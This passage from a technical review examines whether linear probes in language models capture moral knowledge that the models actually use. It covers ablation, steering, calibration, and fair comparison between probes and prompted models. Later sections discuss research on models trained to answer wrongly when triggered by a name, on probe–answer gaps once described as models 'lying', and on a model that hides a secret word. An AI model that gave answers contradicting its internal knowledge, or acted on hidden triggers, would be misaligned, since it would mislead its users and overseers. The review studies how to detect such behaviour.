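Simple geometry explains most of this rise. Suppose the average hidden states for two concepts are m₁ and m₂, and the average for the neutral sentences is n. Measure all three from a common centre, and suppose that they are perpendicular and have the same length L. The directions from neutral to each concept are m₁ − n and m₂ − n, and their product is

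(m₁ − n)·(m₂ − n) = n·n = L²

Each direction has a squared length of 2L², so the cosine is L²/2L² = 0.5, even though the concepts have nothing in common. If each concept has its own neutral average, perpendicular to the rest, the cosine is 0. This calculation uses differences between averages, whereas the study used probe weights, but the study's measured cosines of 0.53 and 0.013 are close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.

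The moral probes had matched neutral partners, so their cosine of 0.26 does not come from a shared neutral set. The similarity also depends on training. In the untrained copy of OLMo-2, the moral directions had an average cosine of 0.06 across layers 6 to 15. This had risen to 0.34 by step 5,000 and fallen to 0.29 by step 36,000.

The component that the moral probes share could be emotional tone rather than morality. The author leaves this possibility open because moral sentences tend to be more emotionally charged than their neutral partners. The non-moral set included sentiment, but one emotional concept can't reveal a component that several emotional concepts share. A suitable control would need several, such as grief, fear and delight in situations where nobody does anything wrong, each with its own neutral partners. If those probes also had an average cosine of about 0.26, emotional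 tone could explain the moral result. The author mentions a control of this kind but did not run it. The possibility is serious because Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads behind moral answers matter about as much for good and bad events in which nobody's conduct is at issue.

Word meanings may also contribute. The average cosine was already 0.216 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little to combine words, and it peaked at only 0.274. The study advises caution about the earliest layers, where the directions changed more when it resampled the training pairs. Even so, the figures suggest that much of the common component comes from individual words rather than an assessment of the whole sentence.

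The probes are also limited by their labels, which distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones rather than right acts from wrong ones. A component common to all six could be specific to morality and still indicate only that a text raises a moral issue.

### Testing probes on text from other sources

The same study tested its probes on 300 short dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. The study had trained the probes only on plain single sentences, and they transferred poorly, with 61% accuracy on OLMo-2 1B and 54% on the 7B version. Yet for every foundation, dilemmas scored higher than their neutral counterparts more than 95% of the time.

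A misplaced cut-off can explain both results, as it can for a prompted model. If the style of the dilemmas raises every score by the same amount, the probe may classify everything as moral and be right half the time, while still ranking every pair correctly.

The low transfer scores on ETHICS may have the same cause. Xu and colleagues' commonsense probe scored 51% on justice, but its direction might have ranked the justice items much better than that accuracy suggests. Their probes stayed very confident when transfer failed, with confidence exceeding accuracy by more than 0.4 in some cases. A shift in the scores would produce this overconfidence by moving most items far to one side of the cut-off. A metric that needs no cut-off, such as AUROC, would show whether the direction still ranked the items well. Without one, uneven transfer neither shows that a model represents different kinds of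 ethics separately nor rules out surface cues.

The 95% result for dilemmas has its own weakness, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated both the training sentences and the dilemmas. Any pattern in how it phrases moral and neutral text would carry over from one to the other. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* therefore also computed directions from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and tested on people. On OLMo-2 7B, the cosines between these directions and the study's own ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty.

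The author takes this as evidence that the directions reflect the model rather than one dataset. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is usually within about 0.03 of zero, so the agreement is not due to chance, but it is weak. Five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate, which lowers the cosines, while a general difference between charged and neutral text could raise them. The evidence would be stronger if the care direction from one dataset were closer to the care direction from the other than to the directions for loyalty or authority.

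Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on Reddit posts. They started from the same kind of vignettes and used GPT-5-mini to expand them to about 200 scenarios per foundation. To compute a direction for each foundation, they subtracted the average hidden state for breaches of social convention, which are a closer comparison than neutral text, from the average for that foundation's scenarios. They then measured how far posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored above non-moral posts, using the signed Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's.

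On standardised scores from Llama-3.1-8B, the distance was 1.71 for care and 0.90 for sanctity. The separation for fairness was weak, and at some layers posts about fairness scored lower on the fairness direction than other posts did. Qwen2.5-7B separated fairness clearly. The results for care and sanctity are good evidence against cues tied to one template, because Reddit posts aren't written like vignettes. The figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer where the separation was largest. Word cues could also explain some of the separation, since posts and vignettes about care probably both mention pain and injury more often than non-moral ones do.

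Translation changes the wording more than paraphrase does, because it replaces every word. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained probes in a Llama-3.1 model on English and Chinese sentences. The sentences come in pairs with the same opening, and each pair has one virtuous and one wicked ending of similar length and grammar. In one pair, the narrator is at an animal shelter and either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy. A single probe sorted the sentences into ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations. At the best layer, it was right 65.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

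These pairs control for length and structure, but their words can reveal the category. Gemini 3 Pro, which generated the pairs, was instructed to include a given word from a dictionary of moral terms in the relevant ending, and each word belongs to one category. A probe could score highly by learning which words go with which category.

Hu and colleagues also trained separate probes in each language and tested them on the other. Some transferred much better in one direction. For care, probes trained on Chinese did about 28 points better on English than probes trained on English did on Chinese. For the virtue side of sanctity, the English probes transferred better, by about 30 points. They suggest cultural reasons, for example that the Confucian idea of *ren* covers more than the English "care". This may be right, but the Chinese sentences came from a separate Chinese dictionary and were not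 translations, so the two sets differ in more than language. A misplaced cut-off could also produce gaps this large.

Successful transfer between languages also doesn't rule out that a probe relies on word cues. A multilingual model may represent "compassion" and its Chinese equivalent in similar ways, so a probe that had learned to rely on the English word would also respond to the Chinese one. A stronger test would translate scenarios that use the same moral words to describe both right and wrong acts, and compare how well the probe ranks them in each language.

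## Does the model use what a moral probe finds?

Even a probe that works on reworded and translated scenarios shows only that the hidden state contains enough information to predict the label. The model may not need that information to produce its answer. To test this, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs and measure the effect on the output.

### Networks store information they don't need

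Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For some networks, they kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help classify them. They trained comparison networks on equally many ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for the tense of new sentences. In one of their four designs, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the network that never needed tense and 82.9% on the comparison network. The two scores were within 3 points of each other in every design, both for tense and for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

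Much of the tense information came from word embeddings already trained on other text. With random embeddings, the two tense probes in the same design scored only about 63%, but their scores were still almost equal. In an artificial task, the networks had to tell whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The c did not affect the correct answer, yet probes could detect it well above chance.

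These networks were far smaller than current language models, and their task was much narrower. Representing harm and blame would help a language model predict what happens next in a story. But the model could use a moral feature to predict that a character will apologise and not use it when asked whether the character did wrong, so a test of whether the model uses a feature has to specify which output it covers.

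### Removing a property and measuring the damage

If a model relies on a property, deleting that property from its hidden states should make its output worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built a test on this idea. For a probe with weights w, they subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Afterwards w·h′ is zero for every text, so the probe can no longer tell texts apart. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

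They applied this to BERT's final hidden states and measured how often BERT could still reproduce the words of a sentence. Before any removal, BERT reproduced 94% of the words.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
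| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe for phrase starts was 26 points more accurate than a constant guess, yet removing the property did no damage. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

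The last column is needed because deleting many directions damages almost any output. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that the original method could fail this check. To remove the 45 tags, the method deleted 765 of BERT's 768 dimensions, after which BERT got 14.6% of words right. Deleting 765 random directions instead left BERT with only 4.9% right, so the damage was no evidence that BERT uses the tags.

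Mean projection gave clearer results. It removes one direction per label, running from the average hidden state of all other examples to the average for that label. Removing 45 directions this way lowered accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random ones. A moral probe has only two labels, whose directions are opposites, so mean projection would remove a single direction and do little other damage.

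Elazar and colleagues used a second check that would not work for moral verdicts. They gave BERT the correct tags back and retrained its output layer to see whether the tags alone could restore its lost performance. A model given the human verdicts could repeat them even if it had never computed a verdict itself.

### Steering and patching

Ablation is the general name for removing a direction or a component, while steering adds a direction. If steering works, the answers should shift further as the added amount grows. Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another:

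1. Run the model on a text about comforting a crying child, and save the output of one component.
2. Run it on a matching text about mocking the child, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the second answer moves towards the first.

The copied values are ones the model produced itself, whereas strong steering can push a hidden state far outside its normal range.

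| Result for a moral probe's direction or a component | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation weakens moral answers | the answers depend on something that the ablation removed | the removed part also carries non-moral information |
| Ablation changes nothing | the answers don't need it | the model has another copy, or later layers rebuild it |
| Steering shifts moral answers | later layers respond to the direction | the direction stands for general approval or an answer letter |
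| Patching shifts moral answers | the component carries part of the difference between the two texts | the difference that it carries is not specifically moral |

Redundancy makes null results hard to interpret. If a model stores the same verdict along two directions and later layers can use either, removing the one the probe found would leave the answer unchanged. Later layers can also recover what researchers remove. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. When they removed it from a layer in the second half of the network, the loss was 17 to 46 points.

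A positive result can also mislead, as the smashed window example shows. There the hidden state contained harm h along direction u and excuse e along direction v, and the probe used w = u − v. Removing w gives

x′ = ((h + e)/2) u + ((h + e)/2) v + everything else

After the ablation, an act with harm and no excuse has the same values as an act with an excuse and no harm. If the model's answers depended only on harm, they would get worse even though the model never subtracted excuse from harm. The ablation would then seem to show that the model uses a verdict that only the probe computes.

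Adding a multiple of u + v instead could distinguish the two cases. This raises harm and excuse equally, so the probe's score stays the same. The model's answers would also stay the same if it relied on the same subtraction as the probe, but they would change if it relied on harm alone. Researchers would first need separate probes for harm and excuse to find u and v.

It is also hard to show that a probe has found hidden moral knowledge. If changing the direction strongly changes the model's moral answers, then those answers already express at least part of what the probe reads. If the answers don't change, the direction could hold a verdict that never reaches them, or information that the model never uses. To support the claim of hidden knowledge, researchers would have to show that the direction affects some other behaviour, such as what the model predicts a character will do next.

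### Moral directions that change more than moral answers

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports a preliminary test on OLMo-2 7B with 48 prompts. Removing the direction for one moral foundation worsened the model's continuations about that foundation more than those about the others. Adding more of the direction moved generated text further towards the foundation. The study did not compare these directions with random ones, so its author does not claim that the model uses them. The directions could also represent topics, since adding a direction for care as a topic would make the model write more about care without making any moral judgment.

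Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, also measured effects on non-moral ratings. They computed a morality direction from the average hidden states for 48 good acts and 48 bad ones. Subtracting the hidden states' component along this direction once gave no reliable result, so they subtracted it twice, which reverses the component's sign. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68.

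The same change improved the model's judgments of price and grammar. Before the change, the model rated a watch as more valuable when the sentence mentioning it also described a good deed. Reversing the direction raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently.

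Cho and colleagues conclude that moral information leaks into other judgments. Their measurements support this better than the idea that the direction represents goodness of every kind, because a sentence's position along it depended on the act and not on grammatical errors. Under either interpretation, measuring only moral ratings would have missed most of what the direction does. If the moral ratings had depended on this direction alone, reversing it would have produced a correlation of about −0.92. The correlation was still 0.68, so the ratings must also have depended on something else in the model.

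The layer where a probe works best may not be the best place to intervene. Huang and colleagues could read the mix of ethical theories most accurately at layer 63 of Llama-3.3-70B, but estimated that steering would reduce switching between theories most at layer 6. This estimate is weak evidence about whether the model uses what the probe finds, because they added one fixed direction to saved hidden states and reapplied the probe without running the rest of the model.

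Steering the models during generation had opposite effects in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama. Without steering, reasoning that stuck to one theory was more accurate than reasoning that switched, by 2.8 points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. Steering widened the gap to 4.0 points in Qwen and eliminated it in Llama. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, so some of the change may not be due to steering.

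### Testing for moral content, other norms and the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues designed their study around the problem that a model component can affect moral answers without being specific to morality. They consider whether such a component responds to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or to the word "morally" in the prompt.

The two phrases in each of their pairs differ in one to three tokens. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which at least four annotators agreed with the intended answers:

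| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | the harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

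The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3. The pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence, which Liga and colleagues call normative, averaged 0.2.

Each phrase appeared in a prompt ending in "is morally" and in an otherwise identical prompt ending in "is". Fourteen Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, completed the prompts. Each prompt's score was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones. The difference in score between the two phrases in a pair measures how much more positively the model completes the better one.

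Liga and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time, copying its output from the better version into the worse. If eᵢₕ is the resulting change in score for pair i and head h, the head's share of the total effect on that pair is

shareᵢₕ = |eᵢₕ| / Σ |eᵢₖ|, summing over all heads k

They used shares because raw effects are misleading. In an earlier comparison, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly different raw effects on moral and descriptive pairs, mainly because almost all heads had larger effects on the moral pairs. For each model, they used a separate set of moral pairs to choose the ten heads that strongly affect its moral answers, so that the heads weren't chosen and tested on the same examples.

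The heads' combined share was about the same on moral and normative pairs, with the ratios mentioned earlier of 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. If the heads responded to moral content, their share should have been larger on the moral pairs. Without the word, they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads, though they should have mattered little if they responded to the word itself.

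Ablation gave similar results. Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' output with its average. When the prompt contained "morally", this removed a median of 23% of the models' preference on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs. Without the word, the medians were 18% and 21%.

Ablating the ten heads also reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS. Across 400 one-sentence scenarios, half with each label, it removed 37 to 39% of the difference, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. Much of the separation between the ETHICS labels therefore depends on parts of the model that it also uses to judge manners and prudence.

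The evidence that the heads matter is weaker when a model chooses between options labelled A and B. Removing them reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, but this reduction was larger than for every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. Xu and colleagues used A-or-B prompts, so their failed steering and this general evaluation may involve partly different components.

### A shared direction and a small moral signal

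Liga and colleagues also built a steering direction from normative pairs, with no moral examples. They subtracted the average hidden state for the worse versions from the average for the better ones, and added the difference to the hidden states of other pairs. In all 14 models, this raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases. Directions computed separately from moral and normative pairs were similar, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.94.

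A moral probe's direction could pass a steering test because it is close to this general direction. That would still be evidence that the probe had not merely learned its labels, since the model would be using an evaluation of its own. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment, so a verdict produced by a shared mechanism can still be moral. But if the mechanism is shared, the probe has not found a separate store of moral knowledge.

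A different mistake is to treat a sparse autoencoder's feature as moral when it mostly responds to a particular word. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set, and researchers often label a feature by the texts that activate it. Liga and colleagues searched 14 of these feature sets, covering seven of the models, and selected features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. On the new pairs, these features mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases ending in "is morally", such as the one about a harvest, as on moral phrases with the same ending. When the word was removed, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its level with the word.

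Removing these features when the word was present changed moral, normative and descriptive judgments alike, so even a feature that mainly detects a word can affect moral answers. But the sparse autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed features that respond to moral content.

The models can tell the five standards apart when asked. A linear classifier reading the output of the ten heads could also identify which standard a pair involved 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did equally well on the output of ten random heads. Yet the ten chosen heads accounted for about the same share of the effect whichever standard applied. A probe can therefore read information from a component even when the component's contribution to the answer hardly depends on that information.

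Elsewhere in the model, the information has a small effect. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues estimated a direction that makes a model more likely to output moral category words, such as "morality". Removing it, or replacing it with another standard's direction, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight. Other preferences fell by less or not at all. They estimated the direction from the category words, not the test pairs, so the effect can't come from fitting those pairs.

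To check whether the models were just recognising typical moral topics, Liga and colleagues wrote 23 matched cases that differ in who bears the consequences. In one case, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt in one version and the driver's own in the other. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the version that endangers someone else in 90% of these cases, so the category information reflects more than the topic.

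But identifying a matter as moral is different from judging it. When Liga and colleagues added the average difference between moral and normative phrases to the hidden states, the models became more likely to call a matter moral when prompted, but they also rated every kind of phrase more negatively. A probe trained to separate moral from neutral text could find a similar direction, which would not show whether the model classifies an act as right or wrong.

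These experiments used short English phrases, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. A larger model might have more specialised moral components. Researchers could check a moral probe by removing its direction and comparing the loss on moral pairs with the loss on pairs about prudence, manners and taste. Only a clearly larger loss on the moral pairs would suggest that the direction is specific to morality.

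## How can a probe and a prompted model be compared fairly?

Comparisons between moral probes and prompted models are rarely on equal terms. A probe trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS can learn from about 14,000 of the annotators' verdicts, while a zero-shot prompt gives the model no solved examples.

### What the labels give a probe

The commonsense labels separate clearly wrong acts from everything else. If a narrator takes the last biscuit without asking, the annotators would probably choose "not wrong", even though the act may be a little selfish. A prompted model could reasonably answer "wrong". During training, a probe can learn from the labels how bad an act has to be before the annotators call it wrong.

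A prompted model has a cut-off too, but nobody has fitted it, and it can depend on details that have nothing to do with morality. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave moral dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked both whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the course when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

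stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

A model with p₊ = 0.4 and p₋ = 0.8 leans slightly towards the course (0.2) but is biased against the word "yes" (−0.4). For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the average pull was −0.91, close to the minimum of −1. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to the order of the options in the prompt.

These were hard dilemmas, where a small change to the prompt can change the answer, so the effect on easy ETHICS items is probably smaller. But a probe's lead over a model prompted with a single yes-or-no question could still come largely from the question's wording.

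### Using the same labels on the model's answers

The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to put labelled examples in the prompt. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested this on a logic task in which Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, but the model answered "YES" for all 1,200.

| Method | Labelled examples used | Accuracy |
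|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | none | 50.0% |
| Prompt with four solved examples | 4 | 81.4% |
| Prompt with a fitted cut-off | about 1,160 | 81.0% |
| Prompt with room for long reasoning | none | 90.2% |
| Probe | about 1,160 | 89.8% |

Four examples closed most of the gap. They mainly moved the model's average score from 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off to almost exactly on it. They only slightly improved how well the scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones (AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.893). Long reasoning closed the whole gap without any labels, so a fair comparison should also let the model reason before it answers.

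However, a prompt may not be an efficient way to use hundreds of labels. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared two ways of using the same five examples to bring models' answers closer to the distribution of human answers. Fitting a regression to the models' outputs helped more consistently than adding the examples to the prompt, although prompting worked better in a few cases.

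Another remedy is to use the labels to fit a cut-off for the difference between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No". In the logic task, the median difference worked equally well as a cut-off, and using it required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. The cut-off has to be refitted for each prompt, because one fitted to one phrasing carried over only partly to others.

The probe may also need a new cut-off when researchers test it on a new kind of text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to detect correct medical statements. For one model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the text. Refitting the cut-off for only the probe or only the prompted model would make the comparison unfair.

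Researchers can go further and apply the probe's own method, logistic regression, to the output score s:

P(y = 1 | s) = σ(a·s + c)

This method fits a slope a as well as a cut-off. The slope can be negative, which helps when a model's scores tend to be higher for the wrong answer. When the prompt in the logic task used "A" and "B" as answers in one of the two possible orders, Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Moving the cut-off would not fix this, but a negative slope would raise the AUROC to 0.97.

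The regression can combine scores from several prompts, such as "Is this act wrong?" and "Is this act acceptable?", but it should use only a few scores, chosen in advance. In most models, each token's score is a weighted sum of the last layer's hidden state. The difference between the Yes and No scores is therefore a linear probe whose weights come from the model's training rather than from the labels. A regression on every token's score could reproduce almost any linear probe on the last layer, so it would no longer test the model's answers.

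Fine-tuning uses the labels most fully, because it updates the whole model, which then answers the questions itself. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning with probing on three sets of factual questions, using the 2019 model GPT2-XL. The fine-tuned model's answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than a probe on the original model on two sets, and 1.7 points lower on the third. On the first two sets, the probe's lead over the original model's answers is poor evidence of knowledge that only hidden states could reveal, because fine-tuning on the same labels made the model's own answers better than the probe's. But fine-tuning may also teach the model the labels, so the fine-tuned model's score doesn't show what the model knew before.

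Finally, researchers can plot accuracy against the number of labels for every method. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports part of such a curve for probes that judge whether a written answer meets a list of criteria. The probes' macro-F1, which weights each class equally, was 0.805 with labels from 100 questions, 0.828 with 500, and 0.834 with 1,000. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 questions, so a prompt with a few dozen examples might be a fair comparison. If a moral probe overtook the prompt only after thousands of labels, its advantage would probably come from the labels.

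### An example of a shrinking gap

The figures below are invented. The test set has 1,000 scenarios, half of them labelled "wrong", and the researchers have another 1,000 labels for fitting.

| Method (invented results) | Correct on 500 "wrong" items | Correct on 500 "not wrong" items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 220 | 480 | 70% |
| Same prompt, fitted cut-off | 410 | 390 | 80% |
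| Probe | 425 | 415 | 84% |

The prompted model rarely answers "wrong", so it misses more than half of the wrong acts. Fitting its cut-off gains 190 correct verdicts on the wrong acts and loses 90 on the others, which reduces the probe's lead from 14 points to 4. The 10-point difference came from the cut-off, so it isn't evidence that the probe found anything missing from the model's output.

A lead of 4 points may also be due to chance. If the probe alone is right on 100 of 1,000 scenarios and the prompt alone on 60, the difference of 40 is about three times its standard error of roughly √160 ≈ 13. With the same proportions in a test set of 200, the difference would be 8 and its standard error nearly 6, so the lead could easily be due to chance. If the lead is real, the probe may be reading a verdict that the output doesn't fully express, or it may have learned more of the annotators' conventions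 than a single cut-off can capture.

### Why probes and answers disagree about facts

When Liu and colleagues did their study, some researchers had described similar gaps on factual questions as models "lying". They compared probes with zero-shot answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and also tried a weighted average of the two. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average |
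|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no search queries) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the probes' advantage to calibration. A method is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The probes were well calibrated, but the model's answers were far from it on BoolQ and CREAK. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many points of accuracy the model lost as a result. On CREAK, however, its answers were barely better than guessing, which is what a badly placed cut-off would produce, and Liu and colleagues thought that better prompts would probably change this result.

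They used "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model's answer confidently wrong, and did not mean to imply that the model had any intention. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The weighted average of the two did better than the probe on SciQ because each method answered some questions that the other got wrong. If the probe were simply a clearer reading of the same knowledge, combining them should have helped less.

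Later work partly supports the calibration account. In the logic task, the probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the Yes–No score's for the smallest model, but only 0.01 higher for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. But a misplaced cut-off cannot explain the 40% relative gap on factual questions mentioned earlier. That gap comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often a method ranked a correct answer to each question above an incorrect one. This measure needs no cut-off. The probe scored higher than the model's output probabilities in all three models, with a relative gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

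The supervision was still unequal, because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 questions and fitted nothing to the output probabilities. This inequality matters less for facts about who wrote a book or married whom than it would for morality. A probe can't learn the answer to a new factual question from labels for other books and couples, whereas labels for some thefts do help to predict the verdict on another.

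### Changing what the probe has to predict

Researchers can train the probe on the model's own verdicts instead of human labels, then measure how often it agrees with human annotators. Suppose the model's answers agree with the annotators on 75% of scenarios, and a probe trained only on those answers agrees on 82%. The extra 7 points can't come from human labels. The probe may have averaged out random errors in the answers, such as those caused by the order of the options, and recovered a more consistent underlying verdict.

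This test can't detect a verdict that is consistently missing from the model's answers, because the probe would learn to leave it out too. So a probe that does no better than the answers isn't evidence against hidden knowledge. The probe might also learn to predict the word "yes" rather than a verdict, so researchers should vary which word means "wrong".

Another option is to score an ordinary probe only on scenarios where the model and the annotators disagree. With two possible verdicts, the probe's answer must match one or the other. A probe that only repeated the model's answers would match the annotators on 0% of these scenarios, however well it did on the full test set.

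*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* compares a probe with Qwen3-4B's own answers on 1,200 logic items. The model got 82 items wrong, and the probe got 52 of those (63.4%) right. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, or about 60 errors. Thirty of these were on items the model also got wrong, so about 30 must have been on items the model got right. The probe therefore corrected 52 mistakes and added about 30, and anyone who looked only at the items the model got wrong would miss the added errors.

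Moral disagreements are harder to interpret. If 6% of the labels are mistaken or disputed and the model disagrees with the annotators on 8% of scenarios, most of the disagreements could involve doubtful labels. A probe that agrees with the annotators' labels in those cases may have learned their habits. A classifier that counts words could also agree with them. If it matched the labels on 80% of all scenarios and its errors were unrelated to the model's, it would also match them on 80% of the disagreements. Researchers should therefore report this classifier's score on the disagreements too.

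A stricter comparison would train the probe only on cases where the model and the annotators agree, and test it on cases where they disagree. The training labels would then match both sets of judgments, so they would not favor either one.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* on models they had trained to make errors. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They therefore knew both the correct answer and the answer the model had learned to give.

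They trained probes on Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, and tested them on Bob prompts. They counted only the examples where Alice and Bob would disagree, so an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the correct answer, and an AUROC of 0 means it follows Bob's answer. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

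In a harder test, they trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. They compared the probe with a floor, from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, from one trained on correct answers in Alice prompts:

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. This is good evidence that a probe can find an answer that the model has learned not to give.

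The reverse experiment supports the worry that probes learn their training labels. Probes trained on Bob's wrong answers tended to keep predicting them in Alice prompts, where the model answers correctly. The hidden states contained enough information to predict either set of answers, and the training labels determined which set the probe predicted.

Models with trained-in errors may also differ from ordinary ones. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained finished models on invented documents. Their method differs from the one used for Alice and Bob, but it had wide side effects. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and probes for truth separated real things from made-up ones much less well. Access to hidden states may not be necessary. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*,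 Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and could recover the word both with and without access to the model's internals.

A moral version would be easy to build, with Alice following the ETHICS labels and Bob ignoring excuses. If a probe trained on Alice prompts still classified the man who smashes a window to rescue his neighbour as innocent in Bob prompts, it would have found something that the model no longer expresses in those prompts. But fine-tuning would have taught the model the ETHICS labels, so this result couldn't show that an ordinary model had reached the same verdict. And unlike with sums, nobody can check whether Alice's moral code is better than Bob's without relying on the human judgments whose influence the test is supposed to exclude.

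### A precedent from grammar

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* comes closer to a fair comparison than most work on moral probes. The study trained its probes without human judgments of grammar, using 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. It then tested the probes on separate collections assembled by linguists, where the errors are much subtler, as in "The cats licked itself".

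The rival score was the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a sentence. The study compared the two by AUROC, and on matched pairs also by how often the grammatical sentence scored higher. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were these:

| Test | Probe | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English), AUROC | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| BLiMP, within matched pairs | 88% | 75% |
| BLiMP-NL (Dutch), AUROC | 0.73 | 0.63 |
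| BLiMP-NL, within matched pairs | 84% | 86% |

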